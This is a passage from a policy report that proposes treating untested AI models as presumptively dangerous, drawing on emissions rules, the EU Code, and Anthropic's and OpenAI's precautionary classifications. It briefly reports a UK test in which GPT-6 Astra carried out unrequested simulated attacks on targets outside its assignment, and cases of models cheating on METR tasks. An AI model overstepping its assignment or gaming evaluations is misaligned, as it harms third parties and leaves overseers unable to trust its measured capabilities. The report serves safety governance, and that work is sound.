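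The Code's elicitation standard requires testers to at least match what the relevant misusers could achieve, and to give the model the tools it is likely to have in ordinary use. Testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to find refusals or software bugs that lower its scores. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests.

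The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' reported practice with this standard. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it records flexible limits on the amount of text the model could generate in cyber tests, and some biology results based on five attempts. With five attempts, testers would miss about 77% of the time an ability that appears in one attempt in twenty.

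The Code also has a rule for one kind of missing test. Signatories must normally have qualified outside evaluators test the model. If a signatory searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none, it may proceed without them. It must then allow for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The signatory chooses how much more cautious to be, and the Code does not require it to assume that the evaluators would have found the capability.

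Another provision lets a signatory give the AI Office its full report up to 15 business days after release if the office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. The signatory must still immediately provide an interim report explaining why the risks are acceptable, including the margins it used, so only the detailed test results can be delayed.

### Relief for models that resemble safe ones

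The Code reduces a signatory's duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. This is a presumption in the opposite direction, because the signatory may treat the new model as safe without running the full set of tests. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. It does not qualify if the signatory foresees a materially different way the model could cause the harm, or knows of a difference in design or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

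A signatory that meets these conditions does not have to commission outside evaluations for that risk, give outside evaluators access after release, or publish a summary of its report. It also does not have to update the report every six months if the model qualifies for every risk the signatory has identified.

This relief is sensible for a small update to a well-tested model, but it depends on low scores, which may reflect poor elicitation. To address this, the Code requires a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. A second weakness is that a reference model that has not gone through the full assessment can still qualify if it was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. An older model with few published tests could therefore serve as the standard of safety, if the signatory knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks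 unacceptable.

If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped. People may use the newer model during that time. Under the emissions rules for CO2 storage, by contrast, an operator that discovers a leak must count emissions from the last date the site was known to be sound.

### The consequences of a missing test

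The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. One set concerned safety, security and independent outside evaluations. If a provider's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model.

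This power resembles the emissions authority's role when an operator submits no report. However, the emissions authority must enter a conservative estimate, while the AI Office may run a test and has no duty to assume the worst until the test is finished. The provider can be fined for failing to evaluate its model, but the fine does not determine which safeguards the model needs.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It also summarised an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to check claims about compute and evaluation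 results. Without such checks, a presumption based on compute would be hard to enforce.

State laws in the US attach even weaker consequences to a missing test. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act presumes that an untested model is dangerous. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes certain false statements or breaks its own safety framework. A developer could therefore face a penalty for skipping a biology test that its framework promised, but not for skipping one it never promised. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies mainly on published frameworks, reports and fines.

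### Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards

Companies have made more specific presumptions than any of these laws. Anthropic first applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Its policy required them for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had this ability, but could no longer rule it out as it had for every earlier model.

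The most direct evidence came from a trial in which small groups had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who could also use Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. Anthropic did not consider this proof that the model had crossed the threshold, but thought the result was too close to rule that out. Participants using Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, averaged 42%, and Anthropic kept its ordinary safeguards for that model.

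Under ASL-3, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers as they pass, to block help with these weapons. It also strengthened the protection of the model's files against theft, for instance by limiting how fast data could leave its systems and requiring two people to authorise access. The company said it might remove or adjust the measures if further evaluation showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, so the presumption was rebuttable.

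Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. If the company could not make the required case that a model was below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. This is very nearly the presumption of capability an emissions regulator might write, except that Anthropic wrote the rule, judged the evidence and could amend the text. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates version 2.2 of the policy to 14 May 2025, eight days before the release.

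### OpenAI's precautionary classifications

OpenAI made a similar choice on 17 July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and run code to complete tasks. The company treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry, for which the threshold was that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that the model met this threshold and was applying the safeguards as a precaution. It trained the model to refuse requests that could serve legitimate or dangerous ends, used automated monitors to check conversations, and prepared to suspend the accounts of users who misused it.

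Under OpenAI's policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide. A committee of the board oversees the process.

OpenAI reasoned the same way about cyberattacks when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It had no definitive evidence that the model met its High threshold but could not rule it out. OpenAI monitored use of the model for signs of attacks and reserved some access for vetted security professionals. These measures addressed misuse by customers and were separate from the safeguards in dispute under California's law.

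The presumption about GPT-6 Astra had the most serious potential consequences, because it concerned OpenAI's Critical level. *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, 2026) reported that on 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had reached that level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, and on 1 September it confirmed the classification. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Selected customers began to receive the model two days later, presumably because OpenAI judged that its protections now met the standard in its policy.

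OpenAI thus held the presumption about Astra for 25 days before confirming it. Later evidence from outside the company supports that caution. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports an experiment by Britain's AI Security Institute on a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a simulated attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute reported this on 28 September, too late to have been the published basis for OpenAI's decision.

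### Inconclusive tests and absent tests

In all four cases the developer had tested the model and found the results too close to a threshold to settle whether the model had crossed it. Anthropic could not rule out the capability in Opus 4 because participants had scored far better with the model's help. A developer that had run no trial would not have had that reason for doubt.

Read literally, Anthropic's 2025 rule could have covered that situation, since a company with no tests cannot make the case that its model is below a threshold. But the rule bound only Anthropic, which was already testing its models. It also applied only after a preliminary screen, which required a full assessment if a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. That could mean four times the effective training compute or six months of accumulated improvements. A model with a smaller advance could keep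 its predecessor's classification, much as under the Code's relief for similar models.

Without a rule for untested models, these policies can discourage testing. A developer that runs a careful trial may find a worrying result and have to add stronger safeguards, while a competitor that skips the trial may not have to add any under its own policy. Under an emissions default, by contrast, a plant that does not measure its emissions still has to surrender allowances.

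The four cases also don't reliably show how companies usually handle doubt, because companies announce their precautions more readily than their favourable assumptions. OpenAI, for example, assumed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. METR likewise relied on a best guess for GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether the benefits of caution outweigh its drawbacks in a particular case is a separate question, and Anthropic and OpenAI had safeguards ready when they chose caution.

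### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The new version relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which are plans for future safety work, and on Risk Reports. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

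The change would probably not have affected Opus 4, since Anthropic had the ASL-3 safeguards ready by its release. It matters when a model reaches a threshold before the company has prepared the corresponding protections. Under the old pledge, presuming the capability would then have stopped development until the safeguards were ready, whatever competitors were doing. Now it may or may not lead to a pause, depending on how far ahead Anthropic is.

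Anthropic does not presume that a model has crossed a threshold every time a result is worrying. In the later *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both findings can be true, because a model may help experts considerably without enabling a new kind of weapon. The safeguards therefore depend on how Anthropic defines the threshold as well as on how it handles uncertainty.

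## How a default for an untested capability could be built

Under current company policies, a developer that runs a test and finds a worrying result may face stricter duties than one that never runs it. An emissions-style rule would remove this advantage of not testing. It would need a trigger that defines when a result is missing, a default value to use in its place, an exit that lets the developer replace the default with real evidence, and a consequence that depends on the value. No published proposal appears to combine these parts for AI, so the design below is adapted from the emissions rules, except for steps credited to a named source.

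### Proposals that come close

Several researchers want to move the burden of proof to developers. *Affirmative safety* (2024) points to other high-risk industries, where the developer or manufacturer must show that its activities keep risk below an acceptable level. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports that Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety. It contrasts their view with Righetti's assumption that policymakers will have to prove that a model is dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that assumes a system is unsafe unless convincing arguments show otherwise.

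These proposals establish who has the burden of proof, but not what to assume until it is met. An emissions authority that receives no report enters a figure in tonnes, but "unsafe until shown otherwise" leaves open whether an untested model needs the safeguards for a moderate hazard or those for an extreme one.

A METR template for companies behind the frontier comes closer to supplying a value. It uses scores on general benchmarks, such as exams in mathematics and programming, as a stand-in for hazard tests. A model counts as below the "pre-hazard" level only if it scores below a set threshold on every listed benchmark, and METR sets these thresholds well below the results of human experts and leading models. The template can thus exempt weak models from expensive tests, but it gives little guidance on how dangerous a model should be presumed to be if it reaches any of these thresholds.

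A draft bill that Anthropic has presented to US lawmakers would instead put the burden of proof on the government. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, developers would have to test their models and let independent evaluators review them routinely. The government could block a release only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* adds that the Commerce Department would have to present its evidence to a federal judge. A developer that skipped a test would break the law, but the government would also have less evidence to stop the release.

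### When a test result counts as missing

The EU treats an hour of chimney data as invalid if the monitor was out of operation, out of range or out of control. Each condition has a rough counterpart in AI testing.

A capability test counts as missing if nobody ran it, or if the developer ran it only on an earlier checkpoint. The duty to test has to fall on the developer, because outside evaluators leave gaps for reasons unrelated to the developer. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* had no measurements for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR said it lacked the capacity to promise full coverage. A default that depended on METR's list would penalise developers for METR's workload. METR's evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks, so a rule could allow a grace period of that length for software tests, but it could not reasonably do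 so for a novice study that takes months.

A test is out of range if the model is too strong for it. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores can no longer separate models of different capabilities. To apply this trigger, someone must first establish where a test's range ends. For example, when METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it constructed an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent on every task. This agent's time horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven tasks that METR considered problematic. METR warned that the method is biased upwards because it picks the luckiest agent on each task.

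The default could apply when the top of a model's confidence interval exceeds the test's limit. Under METR's limit of 16 hours, the result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would count as valid, because its interval ended at 5 hours 50 minutes. The standard reading for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, but its interval extended to 40 hours, so the result would count as missing.

Gas meters can fail at any plant, but saturation affects the strongest models first, so the trigger would apply most often to the models whose hazards matter most. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR has responded by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*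 (2026). These tasks extend the measurable range until models outgrow them too.

A test is out of control if it ran but gave an unreliable result. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) names two causes, test set contamination and annotator error. Contamination, in which a model has seen the questions during training, usually raises the score, so a hazard test would overstate the danger. Annotator error can produce a wrong answer key, which, like weak elicitation, can make a capable model look incapable. Only faults that could lower the score need to trigger the default. An inflated score is still a problem if the model later serves as a reference, because a more capable new model may then look no more capable than the old one.

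Faults can also be discovered after testing has begun. On 12 November 2025, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it was testing, and that METR should ideally rerun the evaluations. METR collected most of its published results after that notice. Under a default rule, the earlier results would have counted as missing from the day they were collected.

Technicians check a gas analyser by feeding it gas of known concentration. METR similarly tested its automated cheating detector on known examples of cheating, and the detector caught 95% of them. An evaluator could likewise try its elicitation methods on a model known to have the hazardous ability. If the methods failed to bring out the ability, the evaluator's negative results on other models would count as missing data.

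The EU also ignores short interruptions, as long as an instrument delivers 80% of an hour's readings. This tolerance does not suit AI evaluations well. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR confirmed cheating in 14 of 385 runs, or about 4%. Marking those runs as failures lowered the estimated time horizon by more than a quarter, from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45. The runs that go wrong may be concentrated among the hardest tasks, which reveal the most about the limits of the model's ability. An AI rule could keep the 80% threshold but apply it separately to each band of difficulty.

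### What to presume

Physics limits how high an emissions estimate can reasonably go, because a tonne of fuel cannot release more carbon than it contains. US rules for power plants use such a limit when they set a maximum potential value as the last-resort substitute for missing data. Nobody can calculate a model's maximum possible ability from its size or training data, so a default for a capability has to come from comparisons with other models or from thresholds set by companies and lawmakers.

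Suppose a developer wants to release a model without testing it. Its last tested version had a time horizon of 12 hours, eight months ago. The strongest tested model from any company with similar training compute reached 20 hours. Stricter safeguards apply from 40 hours, and the strictest from 200. All these figures are invented, and real capability thresholds are not usually expressed in hours. Four possible defaults give these results:

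| Default | Presumed ability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest tested model of similar compute | 20 hours | Ordinary |
| Last tested version, extrapolated along the trend | 48 hours | Stricter |
| Next capability threshold | At least 40 hours | Stricter |
| Every threshold | At least 200 hours | Strictest |

#### The strongest similar model

A default taken from the strongest tested model of similar compute rests on a real result, and developers know their compute early. This default resembles the US practice of filling a gap with readings from hours when the plant ran at a similar output. But training methods improve, so a new model can far exceed an older one that used the same compute. The largest training run has no model of similar compute to compare with. The default will also be too low if the other model's tests failed to elicit its full capability.

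General benchmark scores may identify similar models better than compute does. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering only 23.3% of the possible combinations. They found that two underlying numbers per model explain over 90% of the variation among models on shared benchmarks, and built a tool that uses this pattern to predict missing scores. When they hid known scores and predicted them, half the predictions fell within 4.6 points of the true score. For 27 newly released models, with five known scores each, the median error was 4.83 points.

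The predictions are best guesses, but the tool also gives a 90% interval for each. A regulator could use the top of that interval as the default. If the true score is as likely to fall above the interval as below it, it would exceed the default about 5% of the time, which matches the European Commission's 95% target for emissions estimates.

The method is less reliable for dangerous capabilities, where a hazard rule needs it most, because predictions get worse when few models have scores on a benchmark and published scores on dangerous capabilities are scarce. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also caution that their tool predicts publicly reported scores rather than the results of controlled tests. So if developers publish biology scores that count refusals as failures, the predictions will be too low.

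#### The last test, carried forward

The formula for extrapolating an old result is:

presumed value = last result × 2^(months since the test ÷ doubling time in months)

With a doubling time of four months, a result of 12 hours becomes 12 × 2^(8 ÷ 4) = 48 hours after eight months. This projection depends heavily on the doubling time and the starting figure. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

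The pace may also have changed. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a partly redacted METR study of Anthropic, which concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. That study used a different index of capability. If time horizons sped up in proportion, the 12 hours would grow as follows:

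| Assumption | Presumed value after eight months |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 165 days | 33 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 43 hours |
| Doubling every four months | 48 hours |
| Every four months, with the first result raised by 55%, as METR's GPT-5 figure was | 74 hours |
| 1.3 times the four-month pace | 73 hours |
| Twice the four-month pace | 192 hours |
| Three times the four-month pace | 768 hours |

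The plain calculation is another best guess, so it needs a margin. METR has worked out a cautious version, although it did so to forecast future models, not to fill a gap. In November 2025 it started from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. It combined many plausible values for the model's ability and OpenAI's rate of progress, and moved the starting date back 60 days because OpenAI might have used a similar model internally before the release. It then took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, which for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, about twice what a plain four-month doubling would give. METR concluded that most reasonable calculations would stay below 20 hours, and that a horizon that short was not enough for the two catastrophic risks it was studying.

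The 60-day shift addresses the problem that companies may use their newest models internally for months before releasing them. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used a METR chart to estimate that Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. An extrapolation should therefore start from the date when staff could first use the tested model, if the developer discloses that date.

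It is hard to say whether METR's projected limit held. The standard reading for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was 11.3 hours, below the limit for April, but the two other readings, 71 hours and over 270, were far above it. Another forecast, of the length of task that a model can do without writing out its reasoning, clearly failed. Using data up to April 2026, researchers made a median prediction that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same researchers, now puts that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with 8 minutes at the bottom of the range. A default based on the median trend would have been too low by a factor of at least two on their central estimate.

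A steady doubling can also hide uneven progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all nearly equally difficult for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises fairly regularly with the logarithm of human time, so the finding is a weaker objection to extrapolating from 12 hours to 48. But the trend includes past progress through that range, so a doubling time fitted to it may not hold for longer tasks.

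The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the projections are too high. He cites data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, which show much shorter horizons on real research than the benchmarks suggest, and says the gap is growing. A conservative default may overstate ability, so his objection doesn't rule out using the projections. But it makes a 48-hour figure on METR's tasks weak evidence that a model can work unaided for 48 hours in a laboratory.

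The trend also measures the wrong skills for many hazards. METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the missing test is a biology trial with novices, the software trend can indicate how fast models are improving in general but not what the trial would have found.

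#### The next threshold, or all of them

A power station that overestimates its emissions by 2% pays about 2% more. With a capability threshold, a small change in the estimate has no effect unless it crosses the threshold, and then it changes which safeguards are required. In the example, a doubling time of 165 days gives an estimate of 33 hours and leaves the developer with ordinary safeguards, while a doubling time of four months gives 48 hours and requires stricter ones. Developers and regulators would keep arguing about the doubling time, because the safeguards depend on it.

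Presuming that the model has reached the next threshold above its last accepted result avoids that argument. Nobody has to estimate hours, and the presumed threshold determines which safeguards apply. This default is also the closest to existing practice, since Anthropic and OpenAI each presumed a single level when they applied precautionary safeguards. It fails if a model crosses two thresholds at once. At twice the usual pace, the 12 hours in the example would become 192 in eight months, just short of the second threshold at 200.

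Presuming that an untested model has crossed every capability threshold corresponds to using the maximum potential value in the US emissions rules. This default cannot understate the hazard on the policy's scale, and it gives the developer the strongest reason to test. It would be absurd for a small model, because it would treat a simple chatbot as capable of automating AI research. METR's template for companies behind the frontier could be used to filter out such models.

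The best ordinary default is the next threshold, because it is the simplest value that still reflects what earlier tests found. The extrapolated figure is more useful as a check. If its cautious version reaches a higher threshold, the default should move up to that one. All the thresholds should apply at once only when the developer has no accepted test for the risk and no comparable tested model, and its model fails the screen. This sequence loosely copies the US graded rule, which becomes harsher as the usable record shrinks.

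#### Taking the highest reading

In the third step of that US rule, the operator enters the highest of the last 720 valid readings. An evaluator could likewise use the highest of several plausible results when it cannot decide between them. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR's standard method gave a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. Counting cheating as success and removing the problematic tasks gave about 5 hours 15 minutes. Under this approach, the estimate would be the higher figure, which METR still considered far from concerning.

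For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same rule gives over 270 hours, the highest of the model's three readings and at least 24 times the standard 11.3. That would put the model above both thresholds in the example, although METR judged that it was not significantly beyond the state of the art. The reading also lies outside the range that the tasks can measure, so it is more a sign that the measurement failed than an estimate.

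Using 71 hours instead would be no better supported, because that figure rests on too few long tasks. Entering 40 hours, the top of the standard interval, would understate the model's ability if it would have completed some of the tasks it cheated on without cheating. When a result is outside the test's range, it is more sensible to drop the number and presume the model has reached the next threshold. The highest reading works as a default only if all the disputed readings are within the test's range.

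### How a developer could lift the presumption

An importer avoids the default under the EU border levy by submitting a verified figure. AI evaluators cannot certify a single figure for safety, so the developer would need to submit an argument instead. Companies in nuclear power and aviation already do this with a safety case, which argues from evidence that a system's risk is acceptable in its intended setting. Buhl and colleagues say it must state the objective, the arguments, the evidence and the scope within which they hold.

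Buhl and colleagues sketch an illustrative case in which the objective is to keep the annual probability that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. The developer argues that the system lacks the ability to cause such harm. It uses expert advice to set limits for dangerous capabilities and test results to show that the model stays below them. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that this sketch would be sufficient for a real model. To lift a default, a developer would need only the part of such a case that covers the missing test.

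Statistics set a minimum number of attempts for that part. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, notes that evaluators readily show what a model can do but rarely provide rigorous evidence of what it cannot. It frames the problem as a one-sided hypothesis test against a chosen success rate. If the rule requires 95% confidence that a model succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts, the developer needs about 300 straight failures, or 473 attempts in total if the model succeeds once. A developer that ran 100 attempts without a success would not lift the presumption.

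Running more attempts cannot show that the testers used the right tools. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testers can ever know they have found the best set-up, so they propose that evaluators state and justify the assumptions behind their conclusions. METR did part of this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by listing the assumptions in its risk assessment beside OpenAI's assurances. OpenAI said, for example, that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities and had shared any elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true without independently verifying them. A rule could accept unverified assurances only if a false one carried a penalty, much as operators are liable for a false emissions report.

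Unlike last year's emissions, a capability also changes after release. *Safety Cases* (2024) rates the argument that a model is incapable as potentially strong, but only if the developer demonstrates a large margin of safety, because later scaffolding could make a harmless system dangerous. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes such a margin, which allows for one year of expected improvements from scaffolding and prompting, and for additional training that uses over 10% of the pre-training compute. Once improvements exceed this margin, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

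Suppose an evaluator accepts that a model has a time horizon of 12 hours, against a threshold of 40. The developer expects better tools to raise the horizon to 24 hours within a year. If a new scaffold raises it to 30 hours after three months, the model is still below the threshold, but it has already exceeded the developer's forecast for the year. The presumption would then return until the developer submitted a new case, because the old test result, though accurate, would no longer describe what people can do with the model.

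A developer may eventually be unable to lift the default by showing that its system lacks the capability. *Safety Cases* rates arguments from incapability as weak on scalability, because an AI system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to replicate itself profitably on the internet. Testing would then confirm that the system has the presumed capability. The developer could still argue, as Buhl and colleagues suggest for more dangerous systems, that its safeguards work. This would meet the requirements that the default imposes, but the default would still apply.

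#### Who accepts the evidence

Under the EU emissions rules, an accredited verifier checks the data and a competent authority accepts the report. Buhl and colleagues describe a similar sequence for safety cases. The developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as the board or a regulator receives it. When Anthropic and OpenAI presumed a capability, their own leaders decided whether the evidence was good enough.

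A default would have little force if developers could lift it themselves, so an outside evaluator would have to review the evidence and a public body would have to accept it. In the EU, the AI Office is the obvious candidate for the public body, although the AI Act does not give it this task. In the US, Anthropic's bill would create part of this review system. Tom's Hardware reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and that developers could pay them only if payment did not affect their independence. Evaluators would have to report an imminent danger to the department within 72 hours. Under a default, they would have to certify that danger was absent, which the bill would not require.

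Reviewers could also accept bad arguments. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics say safety cases give a false sense of assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence on whether they work, though most practitioners consider them effective. A public body should therefore be able to reopen a case when new evidence appears, as the European Commission can after exempting a model from the AI Act's presumption.

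### What the default would require

An AI developer does not surrender allowances, so the default needs another consequence. The closest equivalent is to apply the safeguards that the presumed threshold would require, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model's files. If these are not ready, the developer could release the model only to vetted users while outside evaluators finish the tests. For an open-weight model, the developer would have to show through testing that the model is below the threshold before release, because it cannot recall the files afterward.

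Each safeguard is a step, but a regulator could still grade the consequence by the amount of testing the developer has completed. US rules do this for monitors by counting the share of hours with valid data. An AI rule could count the share of risk areas with a valid test. The percentages below are invented to show how such a rule might work:

| Share of risk areas with a valid test | Presumption in the untested areas | Release until tests are complete |
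|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | As the results allow |
| 75% to below 100% | Next threshold | General, with that threshold's safeguards |
| 50% to below 75% | Next threshold | Vetted users only, with outside tests under way |
| Below 50% | Every threshold | None outside the company |

With four risk areas, a developer that had tested for weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks but not for harmful manipulation or the automation of AI research would have covered 50% of them. It could release the model only to vetted users. Adding a valid manipulation test would raise coverage to 75% and allow a general release with safeguards against the remaining risk.

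A simple count gives developers an incentive to do the cheap tests first. A developer could test three areas with question sets, skip the novice study on biological weapons and still reach 75%. Weighting each area by how much harm it could cause would reduce this problem, but the weights would be open to dispute. The authority would also have to write the list of areas, because a developer that wrote its own list could leave out any risk it had not tested.

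#### When a developer prefers not to know

A developer may avoid testing if a test could reveal something worse than the default. Suppose that the safeguards for the next threshold cost a developer $10 million, and that crossing the highest threshold would cost it $200 million because it would have to halt development. The developer thinks there is a 60% chance that a test would clear the model, a 30% chance that it would confirm the next threshold, and a 10% chance that it would reveal the highest. Its expected cost after testing, in millions of dollars and excluding the price of the test, is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 200 = 23. If the default is the next threshold, not testing costs only $10 million, so the developer does not test.

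If the default treats an untested model as having crossed every threshold, submitting no test costs the developer 200 million, and testing is much cheaper. To give the developer time, a regulator could first treat the model as having crossed only the next threshold, then raise the default to every threshold if no valid test arrived by a deadline. A deadline alone does not help if the developer has already run a test privately and disliked the result, so the rule would also have to require developers to register tests before running them and to report every result.

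A developer has even less reason to test if it already applies the next threshold's safeguards to all its models. The default requires no extra safeguards from it, while a test could only add those of the highest threshold. Unless the default rises over time, it has no effect on whether such a developer tests.

Restrictions on public release also don't cover the developer's own staff, who may use the model to build its successor. The safeguards would therefore have to apply from the first day of internal use. Brinton proposes a stricter rule that companies could use only publicly released models for their internal research. This would stop a company from keeping an untested model private while using it to speed up its own research, but it could also push the company to release the model sooner. Combined with the default, the rule would require a developer to complete the tests or apply the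 presumed safeguards before its own researchers could use the model in their work.

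## When presuming a capability is worth its cost

Under a default like this, some developers would pay for safeguards that their models never needed. Three claims could justify that cost. The developer can produce the missing evidence more cheaply than anyone else, its silence is some evidence of a hazard, and missing a real hazard is worse than safeguarding a harmless model. No published source appears to combine these claims into an argument about AI, so the argument was constructed for this report, and the probabilities and costs in its examples are illustrative.

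### Who can produce the evidence

The developer has the model first, including versions that don't refuse requests, and knows how it was trained. An outside evaluator needs the developer's help to get any of this. EU chemicals law similarly places the duty on companies. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH, rests on the principle that manufacturers, importers and business users must ensure that their substances do not harm health or the environment.

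The cheapest source of evidence is not always the most reliable. A developer has a reason to test gently, and a government laboratory may understand pathogens better than a software company does. The claim therefore supports making the developer pay for the tests and open its model to testers, but not letting the developer judge the results.

It is also weaker for companies that adapt someone else's model. If ten firms build products on the same open-weight model, ten separate biology trials would waste money. REACH has a title on sharing data and avoiding unnecessary testing, and it provides for companies that register the same substance to submit data jointly. An AI rule could let one trial of the original model count for every adaptation that is unlikely to have increased the hazard.

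### The cost of missing a hazard

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to require safeguards for an untested model. Let p be the probability that the model has the hazardous capability, C the cost of safeguards on a model that does not need them, and H the extra cost of leaving a hazardous model without them. A presumption wastes C if the capability is absent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Without a presumption, the expected cost is p × H. The presumption is the cheaper choice when:

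p > C ÷ (C + H)

If H is fifty times C, the regulator should presume the capability whenever its probability exceeds 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. The bar changes with the ratio of the two costs:

| H as a multiple of C | Probability above which to presume |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 50 | 2% |
| 500 | 0.2% |

H includes only the harm that the safeguards would have prevented. If attackers can easily get around the classifiers or download an equally capable model from someone else, the safeguards prevent little harm, so H is small and the bar rises. For a model much more capable than any freely available one, H is larger and the bar is lower.

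Nobody can estimate H precisely. If H could be ten times higher or lower than fifty times C, the bar could be anywhere between 0.2% and 17%. A regulator that puts the probability at 20% should still presume the capability, while one that puts it at 5% needs a better estimate of H.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, criticises rules that put the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk and require regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely. He argues that such rules give no direction, because every option, including inaction, creates some risk. This is a good objection to a presumption that considers only H. A rule that also considers C does give direction, though people will disagree about the numbers.

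### How much a negative test should change

Suppose that 20 of every 100 comparable models have the capability, and that tests never detect it in a model that lacks it. A weak test that detects the capability 60% of the time finds it in 12 of the 20 models and misses it in 8. Those 8 and the 80 models without the capability all test negative, so the probability that a model with a negative result has the capability is 8 ÷ 88, or about 9%. A strong test that detects the capability 95% of the time misses only one model, which lowers the probability to 1 ÷ 81, or 1.2%. If the capability is presumed whenever its probability is above 2%, a negative result removes the presumption only when the test is the strong one.

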